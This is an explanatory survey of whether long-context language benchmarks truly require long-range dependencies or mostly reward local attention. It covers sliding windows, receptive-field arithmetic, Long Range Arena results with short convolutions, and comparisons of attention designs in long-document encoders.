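# Whether long-context language tasks need long-range dependencies or mostly reward locality

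## What a long-range dependency is, and how local attention works

Long-context language tasks require a language model to work from a long text, for example to answer a question about a contract, summarise a novel, or find the document in a large collection that settles a query. Such a task has a long-range dependency when the right output depends on text far from where the model makes its prediction, or on combining passages that are far apart. Researchers have proposed many model designs for capturing these dependencies, but simple local attention, in which each word or fragment of a word takes in only the text around it, does surprisingly well. Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks*, trained eight designs under the same conditions and found that the more elaborate ones barely outperformed the simple local ones on question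 answering, classification and retrieval over long documents. Researchers still dispute whether this is because the tasks mostly reward locality.

### Tokens, attention and cost

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, though this varies by model and language. Some benchmarks use single bytes as tokens, which makes the sequence for the same English text about four times as long.

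The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it produces an answer, including the answer itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists current models with windows of up to 1 million tokens and warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or about 400 tokens per page, so a 50-page document has about 20,000 tokens. The "window" in sliding-window attention, described below, is different and much smaller.

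Nearly all the models at issue here are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector of numbers for every token. Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. For each token t the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, all of them vectors. It compares the query of token t with the key of every token i that t may attend to, turns each match into a weight, and gives t the weighted average of the values:

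a(t, i) = exp(q_t · k_i / √d), output(t) = Σ a(t, i) v_i / Σ a(t, i)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The rest of the layer works on each token separately, so attention is the only route by which one part of a text can influence the model's treatment of another part.

Full attention links every pair of tokens directly, so a text of n tokens needs about n² comparisons in each layer. That is 400 million for the 50-page document, and four times as many for a document twice as long. Models that generate text write one token at a time and keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) points out that each new token therefore takes more work to generate than the one before it.

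Developers usually train such a model in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses large amounts of ordinary text without human labels. A text generator learns to predict the next token. An encoder, which reads a whole text at once and produces a representation of it, learns to recover masked words. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues training on examples of one task, such as questions paired with their answers.

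The standard measure of pretraining is perplexity. If the model gave the right token probability p, the loss on that token is −log p, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. (Some papers instead report the base-2 logarithm of perplexity, in bits.) Because the loss is averaged over all tokens, a token that depends on something 10,000 tokens earlier counts no more than any other. If such tokens are rare, a model can miss all of them with little effect on its perplexity.

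### Local attention and its reach

Local attention saves computation by letting each token attend only to tokens near it. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) uses a sliding window of w tokens, half on each side of the current token. With w = 512, the 50-page document needs about 10 million comparisons per layer instead of 400 million, and doubling the document only doubles the work. A text generator cannot look ahead, so its window extends only backward from the current token. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) uses a window of this kind with 4,096 tokens.

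The other common form cuts the text into blocks and lets tokens attend within their own block. This is easier to implement and runs faster, but a token at the edge of a block, which Xiong and colleagues call a "boundary" token, can attend to neighbours on one side only. Window overlap gives these tokens neighbours on both sides by letting each block also attend to half of the block on its left and half of the block on its right. In Xiong and colleagues' models, a block of 128 tokens with 64 more on each side gave every token 256 tokens to attend to. Without overlap, two tokens in different blocks cannot exchange information however many layers the model has, because no layer connects one block to another.

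Most local models therefore add a few global tokens, which attend to every position and to which every position attends. For classification, this is usually a single token at the start of the text, which represents the whole document in the final decision. For question answering, Beltagy and colleagues made all the question tokens global. The number of global tokens does not grow with the document, so they add little computation. They let information move between any two passages in two steps: a global token takes in information from page 3 in one layer, and a token on page 45 gets it from the global token in the next. The amount of information that can move this way is limited because it must all pass through a few vectors. A question token needs only one step, however, because it attends to all fifty pages directly. The "local" models in this literature are thus often not strictly local,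 and Xiong and colleagues removed overlap and global tokens in turn to measure how much each contributes.

Even without global tokens, stacked sliding-window layers carry information further than one window. Suppose a model has three layers and each token attends to itself and two tokens on each side. In the first layer, token 10 draws on tokens 8 to 12. In the second, it attends to the same positions, but token 8 now contains information from tokens 6 and 7, and token 12 from tokens 13 and 14, so token 10 indirectly draws on tokens 6 to 14. The third layer extends this range to tokens 4 to 16. The reach on each side is the number of layers times the number of tokens visible on that side in one layer, here 3 × 2 = 6.

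The same arithmetic applies to models of practical size. Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, trained a 24-layer text generator with a window of 128 tokens, and give its reach as 24 × 128 = 3,072 tokens. That is less than eight pages, so if a question came at the end of the 50-page document, nothing before page 43 could affect the model's answer. *Mistral 7B*, with 32 layers, has a theoretical span of about 131,000 tokens. The exact counts are a little smaller, because a window normally includes the token itself. *LT2* (2026) proves the exact count for a model that applies one layer T times. Each pass adds w − 1 earlier tokens, so the output draws on T(w − 1) + 1 tokens, which is 3,049 for 24 passes and a window of 128.

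These figures are upper limits, and models probably fall well short of them. Vaswani and colleagues noted in 2017 that restricting attention to a neighbourhood of r tokens in a sequence of n lengthens the longest path between two positions from a constant number of steps to about n/r, and that dependencies are harder to learn over longer paths. According to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), the effective reach is far below the number of layers times the window size, grows more slowly than the number of layers, and favours recent tokens. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* gives a lower estimate of about one window, whatever the depth. Averaging dilutes distant information at every layer, and the residual connections, which add a token's old vector to its new one, make the share of distant tokens shrink exponentially. On that estimate,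 *Mistral 7B* would effectively draw on closer to 4,000 tokens than 131,000. The two accounts disagree about whether depth helps at all, but on either one, multiplying layers by window size can show that a dependency is out of a model's range, not that the model uses everything within range.

### Four questions about one document

Long inputs are easily confused with long-range dependencies. In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) object that the field describes its tasks by little more than input length, and so groups very different tasks together. Their example is the Wikipedia entry for New York City. A question about the city's population and a question about whether its mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy use the same text, but the second requires facts from at least two parts of it.

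Illustrating more cases requires a longer document, such as a hypothetical 50-page, 20,000-token annual report from a water company, with a question after the last page.

| Question | Where the evidence lies | What the question adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who signed the report? | Last line of page 50 | Only a long input |
| How many people does the company employ? | One sentence in the middle of page 25 | Evidence far from the question |
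| Who manages each of the three regions? | One sentence each on pages 6, 21 and 44 | Evidence in several distant places |
| Did the region that lost the most water also overspend its repair budget? | A leakage table on page 12 and a budget table on page 38 | Evidence that the model must combine |

The signature question has 20,000 tokens of input but no long-range dependency. The first 49 pages are distractors, text you could delete without changing the right answer, and a model that attended only to the last hundred tokens would do as well as any other.

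The staffing question involves a long-range dependency, since the evidence lies some 10,000 tokens back and the model in Cabannes and colleagues' experiment could not reach it. Yet a single sentence answers the question, and the distance comes more from the layout of the prompt than from the question itself. If the question were asked of each page separately, the answer on page 25 would be only a few lines away. Making the question's tokens global has much the same effect inside the model.

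The evidence about the regional managers is scattered, but each piece can be found without the others. Three people with one page each could each write down a name, and a fourth could combine the notes. In the budget question, information from one passage determines what to look for in another. Someone who had only page 38 could report what every region spent on repairs but would not know which region mattered, because that depends on the table on page 12. Although no single passage contains the answer, a model does not necessarily have to see both tables at once, since a short note with the leakage figures from page 12 would be enough to find the answer on page 38.

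All four questions need very little of the text. Goldman and colleagues call the amount of necessary information a task's scope, and how hard that information is to find its dispersion. Dispersion depends partly on how much irrelevant text lies between the pieces. A task can have a large scope and little dispersion. Counting the syllables in a document, another of their examples, requires every word, but the words are easy to find.

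### Local tasks, locality bias and position bias

The signature and staffing questions are both local tasks because one short passage contains the answer, wherever that passage lies in the input. Locality is a property of the task, but researchers often infer it from model scores. Beltagy and colleagues compared Longformer with RoBERTa, an ordinary encoder that had to process long texts in separate segments of at most 512 tokens. On WikiHop, where the answer depends on a chain of facts from several articles, Longformer scored 75.0 and RoBERTa 72.4. On TriviaQA's trivia questions the scores were closer, at 75.2 and 74.3, which the researchers attributed to local context often being sufficient. That explanation is plausible, but the scores alone do not show where the evidence lay.

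Locality bias, by contrast, is a model's preference for nearby tokens. It can be built into the design, as with a sliding window, or learned in training. Beltagy and colleagues relied on the learned kind when they extended RoBERTa from 512 positions to 4,096. Earlier analysis of BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, had found that its attention strongly favoured neighbouring tokens, so they copied the 512 trained position vectors eight times to preserve that local pattern. Before any further training, the extended model's loss on masked words was 1.96 bits, against 10.3 bits with random vectors in the new positions. This gap is weak evidence of locality bias, because random vectors would disrupt any model. Stronger evidence is that the copied version, which used a sliding window, came close to the original RoBERTa's loss of 1.85 bits.

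Cabannes and colleagues built hybrid models that alternate sliding-window layers with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size memory along the whole text, and varied only the window size. Of the fixed sizes, a window of 2,048 tokens gave the best perplexity, 2.523 against 2.551 for a window of 128. But that hybrid almost never found a single fact planted in 131,000 tokens of text, while hybrids with short windows found it around 30% of the time. In the researchers' explanation, most dependencies in the training text fell within 2,048 tokens, so the model learned to rely on the window and its long-term memory was barely trained.

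Position bias concerns where the relevant text appears in a document. Xiong and colleagues suspected it in their retrieval task because the passages that answer the questions tend to come at the beginning of Wikipedia pages. A model trained on such data may also learn to rely on the beginning, which is also called position bias. Researchers use such terms loosely. Xiong and colleagues, for example, describe tasks as depending on "locality bias" when they mean that the tasks are local.

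The staffing question shows why it matters to distinguish locality from position bias. The 50-page report splits into 40 blocks of 512 tokens. The first block ends early on page 2, and the sentence about employees is in block 20. A model that reads each block separately, along with the question, and keeps its most confident answer can answer correctly without linking any blocks. A model that reads only the first block can only guess. The task is therefore local, but the beginning of the document is useless for it. If the sentence were on page 1, both models would succeed, and we couldn't tell from their scores whether the task rewards attention to any short passage or only to the opening one. A data set can also have a strong position bias without containing any local tasks, as it would if every question required facts from all of the first ten pages and nothing later.

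## Three explanations for why local models do so well

Local models score well on long documents, which is puzzling because the answer might depend on any part of the document. Xiong and colleagues found that removing window overlap from their best local model did not lower its scores on long-document tasks. They suggested that either the tasks "still highly depend on locality bias", with little distant information worth carrying between blocks, or overlap is a poor way of carrying it. Other researchers have since defended broader versions of both explanations. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) adds a third, that the information may well lie far apart but a model can collect it a piece at a time.

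### The tasks are local

A local model cannot use distant text. If it still scores about as well as the best long-range models, distant text contributes almost nothing to the results, and the task is local, at least as the benchmark poses it. Researchers have made this argument about three kinds of task.

*On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a widely used test of long-range modelling mostly rewards a preference for nearby elements and an ability to learn from little data. The test has inputs of up to 16,384 elements, including text split into single bytes, images flattened into a line of pixels, and nested arithmetic. A model that reads bytes must first learn to assemble letters into words, which takes only neighbouring bytes, and image recognition likewise starts from small patches. The designs that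 did best on the benchmark also give an element less weight the further away it is, which is an odd way to capture long-range dependencies, and they have not matched the transformer's success outside the benchmark. To check their conclusion, Miralles-González and colleagues trained convolutional models, whose reach the designer fixes in advance.

They attribute the local models' strong results to the benchmark and do not deny that long-range dependencies matter. They accept that such dependencies may matter in one of its tasks, Pathfinder, where a model must judge whether a dashed line connects two points that may be far apart in the image. They also leave open how much of the arithmetic score local patterns explain.

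In document ranking, a model scores documents by their relevance to a search query. The FirstP baseline gives the same model at most the first 512 tokens of each document, so any advantage over FirstP must come from the rest of the document. In *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking*, Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2025) saw little advantage on the standard collections and attributed this to position bias, since most relevant passages occur early. The comparison alone can't establish that, because a model unable to use the later text would also tie with FirstP. Boytsov and colleagues therefore looked directly at where the relevant passages occur, and built a collection called MS MARCO FarRelevant. They describe each of its documents as containing exactly one relevant passage, which never starts before token 512.

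In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that in most natural-language sequences, a short stretch of immediately preceding text is enough to predict a valid next token. They use large language models as a stand-in for the statistics of the language. For tokens that a model predicts correctly and confidently, they measure how little of the preceding text it needs to do so. They use only these tokens so that the measurements reflect the text and not the model's weaknesses. They find indirect support in n-gram models, which predict from short runs of preceding tokens and have proved a useful complement to neural models.

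"Local" means something different in each of these arguments. The useful patterns in the byte-level tasks are short but may occur anywhere. In document ranking, the useful passage is near the start, and in next-token prediction, the useful text is the most recent. Evidence for one argument is therefore not evidence for the others. A model that kept only the last hundred tokens of a web page would probably predict the next word well but rank the page badly.

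### The need is real but hidden

A tie between a local model and a long-range model shows only that the local model matches current long-range models on current metrics. This is weak evidence that the task mostly rewards locality if the long-range models fail to use distant text, or if using it well would barely change their scores.

Qin, Feng and Van Durme (2022), in *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers*, argue that some long-range mechanisms do fail in this way and suggest why. XLNet, which reads a text in segments and stores vectors from earlier segments as a memory, learned mainly by predicting masked words, a task that seldom requires distant text. Its training also sends no corrections back into the stored memory, so the model may never learn to store what later segments will need. Performer approximates attention to save computation, and the small errors accumulate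 from layer to layer. If they are right, adding a long-range mechanism to a model does not give it long-range information, and removing the mechanism does not hurt performance even on a task that needs the information.

Qin and colleagues do not apply this to every design or task. They recommend global tokens when a question can guide the reading, and they consider short-range models run on separate chunks to be competitive for ordinary classification or token-level prediction.

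They also object to the usual scores, including perplexity. A benchmark average can hide rare failures just as perplexity can. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, ten of which have distant evidence. A long-range model answers 80% of both kinds correctly, including eight of the ten. A local model answers 80% of the other 990 correctly and none of the ten. The overall scores are 80.0% and 79.2%, a gap smaller than the sampling error of either score, about 1.3 points. To expose such gaps, Qin and colleagues broke down their scores on coreference, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing, by the distance between the two expressions.

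The Chinese AI company MiniMax (2025) came to a similar view of benchmarks while developing its own models. In explaining why its M2 model uses full attention, the company argues that efficient attention always makes a model worse at something, and that the difficulty is finding out what. An earlier hybrid of full and efficient attention looked as good as full attention on the leaderboards of the time, and its weakness in multi-step reasoning became obvious only at a larger scale. Finding such weaknesses early takes a lot of computation, because harder tasks need more of it to give a statistically significant result.

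Goldman and colleagues attribute the problem to the choice of tasks. In their survey, most long-context tasks have a small scope, and those with the largest scope are artificial ones whose evidence is easy to find, such as listing the most common words in a text. Few tasks combine a large scope with high dispersion. They say this is partly because long, coherent texts are scarce, and partly because it is convenient to lengthen existing short tasks or pad them with distractors. They acknowledge that their classification is loose, since they placed the tasks by judgement and gave no formal measure of scope. Goldman and colleagues largely agree with those who call the benchmark tasks local, but differ in treating this as a gap in the benchmarks that leaves the hardest uses of long text mostly untested.

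The work of Vakilian and colleagues supports both sides. They point out that if most tokens need only nearby text, perplexity is skewed towards short-range dependencies and may conceal progress on long ones. They also suspect that training on such text teaches models to favour whatever the local context makes likely, which would make locality in ordinary text one cause of weak long-range mechanisms. However, their sample contains only tokens that a model already predicts correctly, so it excludes tokens the model gets wrong because it fails to use distant evidence, and the context those tokens need is never measured.

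### Scattered evidence, read in pieces

Belcak and colleagues do not dispute that the evidence for a task can be large or widely scattered. Their question is whether a model must have all of it in its context at once, and their argument that it need not runs roughly as follows:

1. Long contexts arise in two ways. Either the input is long, or the model takes many actions and the record of them keeps growing.
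2. A long input does not have to enter the context. Software can store it as a file and give the model a tool for reading parts of it, which turns the task into a series of actions.
3. The record of a long series of actions doesn't have to stay in the context either. The model can replace it from time to time with a short summary, a step called compaction, and continue from there.
4. So neither a long input nor a long series of actions shows that a model needs a long context.

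The obvious objection is that summaries lose information. Belcak and colleagues give an example themselves, in which an agent (a model that acts through tools) tosses a coin many times and must later report the result of one particular toss. No summary of fixed length can hold every result, so the agent will eventually fail. They propose saving the full record outside the context, so that the agent can look up the toss when it needs it without holding every result in context.

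Belcak and colleagues also appeal to the theory of computation, which defines a computable problem as one that can be solved by taking in a bounded amount of input at a time with a finite number of states of mind. This definition concerns what is possible, and is little evidence of how much work a task takes or how well a language model will choose what to read. For example, to find any two contradictory statements in the 50-page annual report, a reader who could hold only two pages at a time and took no notes would have to compare 1,225 pairs of pages. Good notes would greatly reduce the work, but the reader would have to write them before knowing which statements mattered. Belcak and colleagues accept that some tasks may still benefit from long context, and do not claim to have proved that short contexts suffice for every task.

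Their "short" context is also much longer than the local attention windows in the encoder studies. They mean roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, or 40 to 125 pages, and would call a context long at around 256,000. Most context sizes in their short range would fit the whole annual report, while a block of 512 tokens holds little more than a page. Their argument therefore gives no reason to think that a window of a few hundred tokens is enough. If they are right, many tasks do have long-range dependencies, but a model can handle them through a series of short readings, without attention that spans the whole text.

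### Telling the explanations apart

Xiong and colleagues tried to find out whether nearby text is enough by varying the block size in a model without overlap. Larger blocks should add little if it is, but should help if the tasks need more context and overlap fails to supply it. However, a larger block both lets tokens attend further and leaves fewer tokens at block boundaries, so a gain could come from either change. Their largest block was 512 tokens, too small to test whether the tasks need evidence from ten pages away.

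Other changes to the task or the model separate the explanations better. The table splits the hidden-need explanation into two, failing mechanisms and coarse scores, because they lead to opposite predictions in some cases. Some predictions come from the researchers, and the rest follow from their premises.

| Change | If the tasks are local | If long-range mechanisms fail | If the scores are too coarse | If a model can gather the evidence in pieces |
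| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shrink the attention window | Scores hold until the window is smaller than the key passage | Scores hold, because the model was not using distant text | The average barely moves, but items with distant evidence suffer | Scores fall for a model that answers in one pass, but not for one that can reread and take notes |
| Move the evidence further into the document | Models that read only the opening fail; models that read every block recover with retraining | Long-range models fail too, even after retraining | Long-range models open a visible lead | A model that can search the text still finds it |
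| Remove distractors | Little change | Scores rise, because the evidence is now close together | Local models improve, but only on items whose evidence was distant | A one-pass model gains; a selective reader was already skipping them |
| Improve the long-range mechanism | No gain | Scores rise | The gain shows only on items with distant evidence | A one-pass model catches up with one that rereads |
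| Score only items with distant evidence | Few items remain | Local and long-range models do equally badly | Long-range models lead clearly | A short-context model that can reread matches one given the full text |

Shrinking the window is among the easiest of these experiments and one of the least informative, since the average score holds up under three of the four assumptions. Moving the evidence or scoring only the distant items separates them much better. Several could also be true together, of different tasks or even of the same one. The disagreement comes down to a few questions:

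- How common is distant evidence, in the benchmarks and in what people actually do with long documents? A benchmark can be local when the work it stands for is not.
- When the evidence is distant, does a long-range model use it after training on examples of that kind? Without such training, a ranker that has learned to rely on the opening of a document looks the same as one whose mechanism doesn't work.
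- How much room is there above the best current score? Matching a long-range model that is nearly perfect is good evidence that a task is local, while matching one that gets half the answers wrong is not.
- Can a model tell, while reading one passage, what it will need from that passage later? If it can't, can it afford to go back?
- How short is the context in question? A result for 50,000 tokens doesn't settle the matter for 512.

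## Long Range Arena text tasks solved by short convolutions

Long Range Arena is a set of six classification tasks with inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 elements, and a standard test of whether a model can handle long-range dependencies. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020), in *Long Range Arena*, built it because the designers of each new substitute for full attention chose their own tasks, which made the results hard to compare. They ruled out pretraining, so that scores would reflect a model's design and not the text it had already seen, and kept the tasks light enough for researchers without large computing budgets. Three of the tasks use text or symbols:

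- In the film review task (Text), the model reads a review from the website IMDb and decides whether it is positive or negative.
- In the citation task (Retrieval), the model reads two research papers and decides whether a citation links them.
- In the nested list task (ListOps), the model works out the value of an expression such as [MAX 2 [MIN 7 4] 3 [MEDIAN 1 6 8]], which is 6. The real expressions have up to 2,000 symbols, and the answer is always a single digit.

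The other three use images, which the model receives as a single line of pixels.

### How a film review becomes a long input

Most film reviews are short, so Tay and colleagues split them into single bytes, roughly one per letter, "to simulate a longer input sequence". They cut or padded each review to 4,000 bytes, which is about 1,000 ordinary tokens or two and a half pages. They did the same with the papers.

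Byte-level input makes the task harder. Tay and colleagues note that models without pretraining score in the high 80s on the reviews split into words and in the mid 60s on the same reviews split into characters. The extra work lies in assembling neighbouring letters into words, because the splitting doesn't move the clues in a review further apart in the text.

To show that the tasks require distant information, Tay and colleagues took their best ordinary transformer for each task and measured the average distance between each token and the tokens it attended to, weighted by attention strength. The distances were large on every task. But this measures the behavior of one model rather than the requirements of the task, and the model for the reviews was right only 64% of the time. A model that had learned nothing and spread its attention evenly over 4,000 bytes would have an average distance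 of about 1,333. Tay and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might attend over shorter ranges.

The scores in "Long Range Arena" seemed to suggest that its tasks needed long-range dependencies. Of the eleven models tested, the one with purely local attention had the lowest average accuracy, 46.06% against 54.39% for full attention. On movie reviews it got 52.98%, barely better than guessing.

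### Networks that see 25 bytes at a time

Miralles-González and colleagues used convolutional networks to test directly whether the tasks need long-range dependencies. A convolutional layer computes each element's new vector from that element and its immediate neighbours, using the same learned weights at every position. The kernel size is the number of elements used for each vector, so a kernel of 7 covers the element itself and three neighbours on each side. Each further layer extends the reach by the same amount, as with sliding windows. These networks have no global tokens, so nothing beyond that reach can affect an element's vector.

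They tried six kernel sizes, with four layers for the reviews and citations and six for the other tasks. They compared the results with the published scores of MEGA, which combines attention with running averages whose weights shrink with distance and was then the best design on the benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent and the reach on each side.

| Kernel size | Reach, text tasks | Reviews | Citations | Reach, other tasks | Nested lists | Pathfinder (image) |
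| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8 | 88.96 | 90.32 | 12 | 45.24 | 51.80 |
| 7 | 12 | 90.61 | 90.48 | 18 | 49.26 | 51.42 |
| 11 | 20 | 90.56 | 90.41 | 30 | 50.59 | 51.56 |
| 21 | 40 | 90.26 | 89.71 | 60 | 52.28 | 52.01 |
| 31 | 60 | 89.33 | 89.46 | 90 | 52.93 | 51.20 |
| 61 | 120 | 85.41 | 89.04 | 180 | 52.73 | 72.28 |
| MEGA | whole input | 90.43 | 91.25 | whole input | 63.14 | 96.01 |

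With a kernel of 7 and four layers, each vector depends on its own byte and the 12 on either side. These 25 bytes are the length of "a dull film with two good". That network classified 90.61% of the reviews correctly, against MEGA's 90.43%. The difference means little, because MEGA scored 90.92% when Miralles-González and colleagues retrained it. On citations, the same network came within a percentage point of MEGA. Larger kernels lowered the review scores, probably because the extra weights made it easier to memorise the training reviews.

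The network still has to reach one verdict on the whole review. It does this by mean pooling, which means that it averages the final vectors of all n positions and passes the average to a classifier g:

verdict = g( (1/n) Σ f(x_{t−12}, …, x_{t+12}) )

where f stands for the four convolutional layers and the sum runs over every position t. Every byte contributes to the verdict, and the average does bring together passages thousands of bytes apart, so this could be mistaken for a long-range dependency. But what f finds at one place does not depend on the text anywhere else, and the average takes no account of order or distance. If you shuffled the paragraphs of a review, the average would hardly change. The network is in effect keeping a tally, as in the syllable count described earlier.

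A review would have a long-range dependency if, for example, it opened with "Here is what my brother thought", listed ten complaints, and ended by disagreeing with all of them. The opening changes how the complaints should count, but a model that averages 25-byte snippets keeps no record of whose complaints they were. Such reviews may be rare, or MEGA may handle them no better than the averaging model does. Both models misclassify about one review in ten, and those errors could include reviews that need long-range context.

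The benchmark's rules for the citation task favour counting local features. The model must compress each paper into one vector before comparing the two, so it can't look up a phrase from one paper in the other. Averages of each paper's local features could show that both are about parsing, for example, which is probably enough to decide most pairs.

### Where a short reach is not enough

On the nested lists, the convolutional networks stop improving at about 53% accuracy, ten points below MEGA. Something beyond local features evidently helps, but no model in these comparisons has learned to evaluate the expressions fully. The answer is partly predictable from the outermost operation, which comes first in the input. It is usually 0 for MIN, usually 9 for MAX, and most often 4 for MEDIAN. Miralles-González and colleagues calculate that always answering 0, or always 9, would be right about 17%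 of the time, and that using only the outermost operation would be right about 36% of the time.

These two figures closely match the scores from 2020, when local attention scored 15.82%, Performer, a fast approximation of full attention, 18.01%, and full attention itself 36.37%. Tay and colleagues took the margin over chance as a sign that the models were learning the task, but most of the better ones had probably learned to read the first symbol. Even a transformer that scored about 63% did no better than chance when the outermost operation was a sum modulo 10, where every term matters. The ten-point gap is therefore weak evidence about long-range dependencies.

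The nested-list task affected the overall ranking on Long Range Arena. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) recomputed the ranking for different subsets of the tasks. BigBird, which combines local attention with global and random links, fell from first to third when the nested lists were left out.

Pathfinder, the dashed-line task, is a much better test of long-range dependencies. Its pictures are 32 by 32 pixels and contain other dashed lines as distractors, which is why *LapMerge* (2026) describes local cues as uninformative. The convolutional networks stayed within about two points of chance until the kernel reached 61. They read the picture row by row, so a pixel is 32 positions away from the one directly below it. A reach of 90 positions covers less than three rows, and a reach of 180 covers between five and six. Even a reach of 180 gave only 72.28%, against MEGA's 96.01%. The benchmark does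 therefore contain a long-range dependency, but in an image task.

*WaveSSM* (2026) reports that a model with a strong locality bias beat S4, a recurrent model designed for long-range dependencies, on the Long Range Arena tasks involving reviews, citations, nested lists and image classification. But some variants of the model failed on Pathfinder, and all of them failed on Path-X, the 16,384-pixel version of Pathfinder.

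### Why attention did so badly at first

Full attention can see the whole review, yet it scored only 64% on the reviews, while 25 bytes at a time are enough for 90%. The gap seems to come from training. *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2024) kept the original model sizes but first trained the model, without labels, to fill in masked elements of the task's own training inputs. Accuracy rose from 64.27% to 89.27% on the reviews, from 57.46% to 88.64% on the citations and from 36.37% to 59.75% on the nested lists. A larger transformer with a better encoding of positions averaged 86.21% over all six tasks, against 86.09% for S4.

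Amos and colleagues conclude that this step teaches models to capture distant dependencies. For the text tasks, Miralles-González and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that a model fills in a missing letter mainly from the letters next to it, and so learns to assemble words. Their short convolutions support this explanation because they reach the same scores but cannot use distant text.

Zimerman and Wolf (2023), in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, made attention more local by weakening the match between two tokens exponentially with distance and smoothing the resulting weights. This raised average accuracy from 54.39% to 73.99%, and accuracy on the reviews from 64.27% to 79.28%, without adding learned weights. They argue that locality and long range are compatible because layers can chain local links into distant ones, and they support this by showing that accuracy drops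 as they cut attention into smaller blocks. The size of the drop varied greatly by task. With blocks of 128, accuracy on Pathfinder, which involves following a dashed line step by step, fell from 81.62% to 54.61%. Accuracy on the reviews only went from 79.28% to 79.11%, so that task hardly seems to need chains of local links.

Xiong and colleagues found in 2021 that the differences first reported between attention designs mostly disappear with proper tuning. They trained small two-layer encoders with eight designs on the three text and symbol tasks until the results stopped improving. Average scores ranged from 59.3% to 61.7%, with sliding-window attention at 61.6%. On the citation task, sliding-window attention scored 81.6%, compared with 53.39% for local attention in the original tests.

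The tie among the eight models is weaker evidence of locality than the convolution results, because all eight did poorly. Their scores on the nested lists, 37.1% to 37.9%, are about what a model gets from the outermost operation alone. On the reviews, the best of them scored 66.1%, more than 24 points below a network with a reach of 12 bytes, so they were missing even nearby clues. The tie does show that the benchmark is a poor guide to choosing a design, since the same eight models diverged widely once Xiong and colleagues pretrained them and tested them on real documents.

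### Use of the benchmark since 2025

Many researchers still treat a good score on Long Range Arena as proof of long-range ability. *Preconditioned Attention* (2026) describes the tasks as "specifically designed to evaluate this capability". Mamba, a recurrent design that does well on ordinary language, scores low on the benchmark. In *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing*, Yu and Erichson (2025) infer from these scores that Mamba struggles with long sequences, and they redesign it until it outperforms S4 on the benchmark.

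Other papers make weaker claims. *Naju* (2026) presents its results as a sign that a new recurrent design remains competitive outside synthetic memory tests, and concedes that the benchmark does not isolate memory as cleanly as those tests do. Its highest score on the review task is 88.7%, for Mamba-2, and the highest in *Gaussian Mixture Attention* (2026) is 82.12%, for Mamba. Both are below the 90.61% of the convolutional network with a kernel of 7. The training procedures differ, so these numbers don't rank the designs. But they are no evidence that the models use distant text, since a network that uses only 25 bytes at a time can score higher.

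Miralles-González and colleagues recommend artificial tasks like Pathfinder, where the designer can set how far apart the evidence lies, as a better test of long-range ability. They consider natural language less suitable because it is hard to write language tasks that both require distant text and take little compute to train on.

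## Removing window overlap and global tokens from long-document encoders

Xiong and colleagues at Meta compared eight attention designs on Long Range Arena, then pretrained an encoder of each kind on long texts and fine-tuned it on three practical tasks. Finally, they removed the long-range links from their best local model to see which ones it needed. The encoders date from 2021, are small by today's standards and read at most 4,096 tokens, about ten pages. But the team kept nearly everything except the attention step the same, which makes the results easier to interpret than most.

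### Eight encoders trained alike

Each model had the architecture of RoBERTa-large, with 24 layers and a vector of 1,024 numbers for each token. It learned to recover masked words in Wikipedia articles, books, news and stories over 100,000 training steps of about a million tokens each. Xiong and colleagues trained every model from scratch, whereas Longformer and BigBird had started from RoBERTa's trained weights. Some of the eight designs cannot use those weights properly, and in early trials, starting from them gave the local models a large advantage. The team adjusted each design to use roughly 16 gigabytes of memory on a 4,096-token input.

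For TriviaQA, the model marks the stretch of a Wikipedia article that answers a trivia question. F1 gives partial credit when the marked words overlap with the right answer. For Hyperpartisan, the model decides whether a news article takes an extreme political position. (The third task was document retrieval, where the model with overlapping blocks also came first.)

| Design | What each token attends to | Global tokens | Perplexity | TriviaQA F1 | Hyperpartisan accuracy |
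| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlapping blocks | Its own block of 128 tokens and 64 more on each side | Yes | 3.39 | 72.9 | 95.0 |
| Long-Short | Nearby tokens and a compressed version of the whole text | Yes | 3.36 | 71.4 | 91.5 |
| Sliding window | The 256 tokens around it | Yes | 3.47 | 70.7 | 95.3 |
| Sinkhorn | Its own block and another that the model learns to match with it | Yes | 4.03 | 68.5 | 95.0 |
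| Reformer | Tokens that a hashing function puts in the same group | Yes | 3.63 | 67.5 | 92.2 |
| Linformer | The whole text, compressed eightfold | No | 4.14 | 65.2 | 88.7 |
| Nyström | The whole text, approximated from a sample of the attention weights | No | 3.79 | 57.3 | 89.5 |
| Performer | The whole text, approximated with random projections | No | 5.58 | 31.9 | 94.9 |

Overlapping blocks, the simplest design to implement, had the best TriviaQA score, and only Long-Short, which also includes local attention, had lower perplexity. Some of the other designs run faster, so the team repeated part of the comparison with equal training time instead of equal training steps. Overlapping blocks still had lower perplexity than Linformer or Performer.

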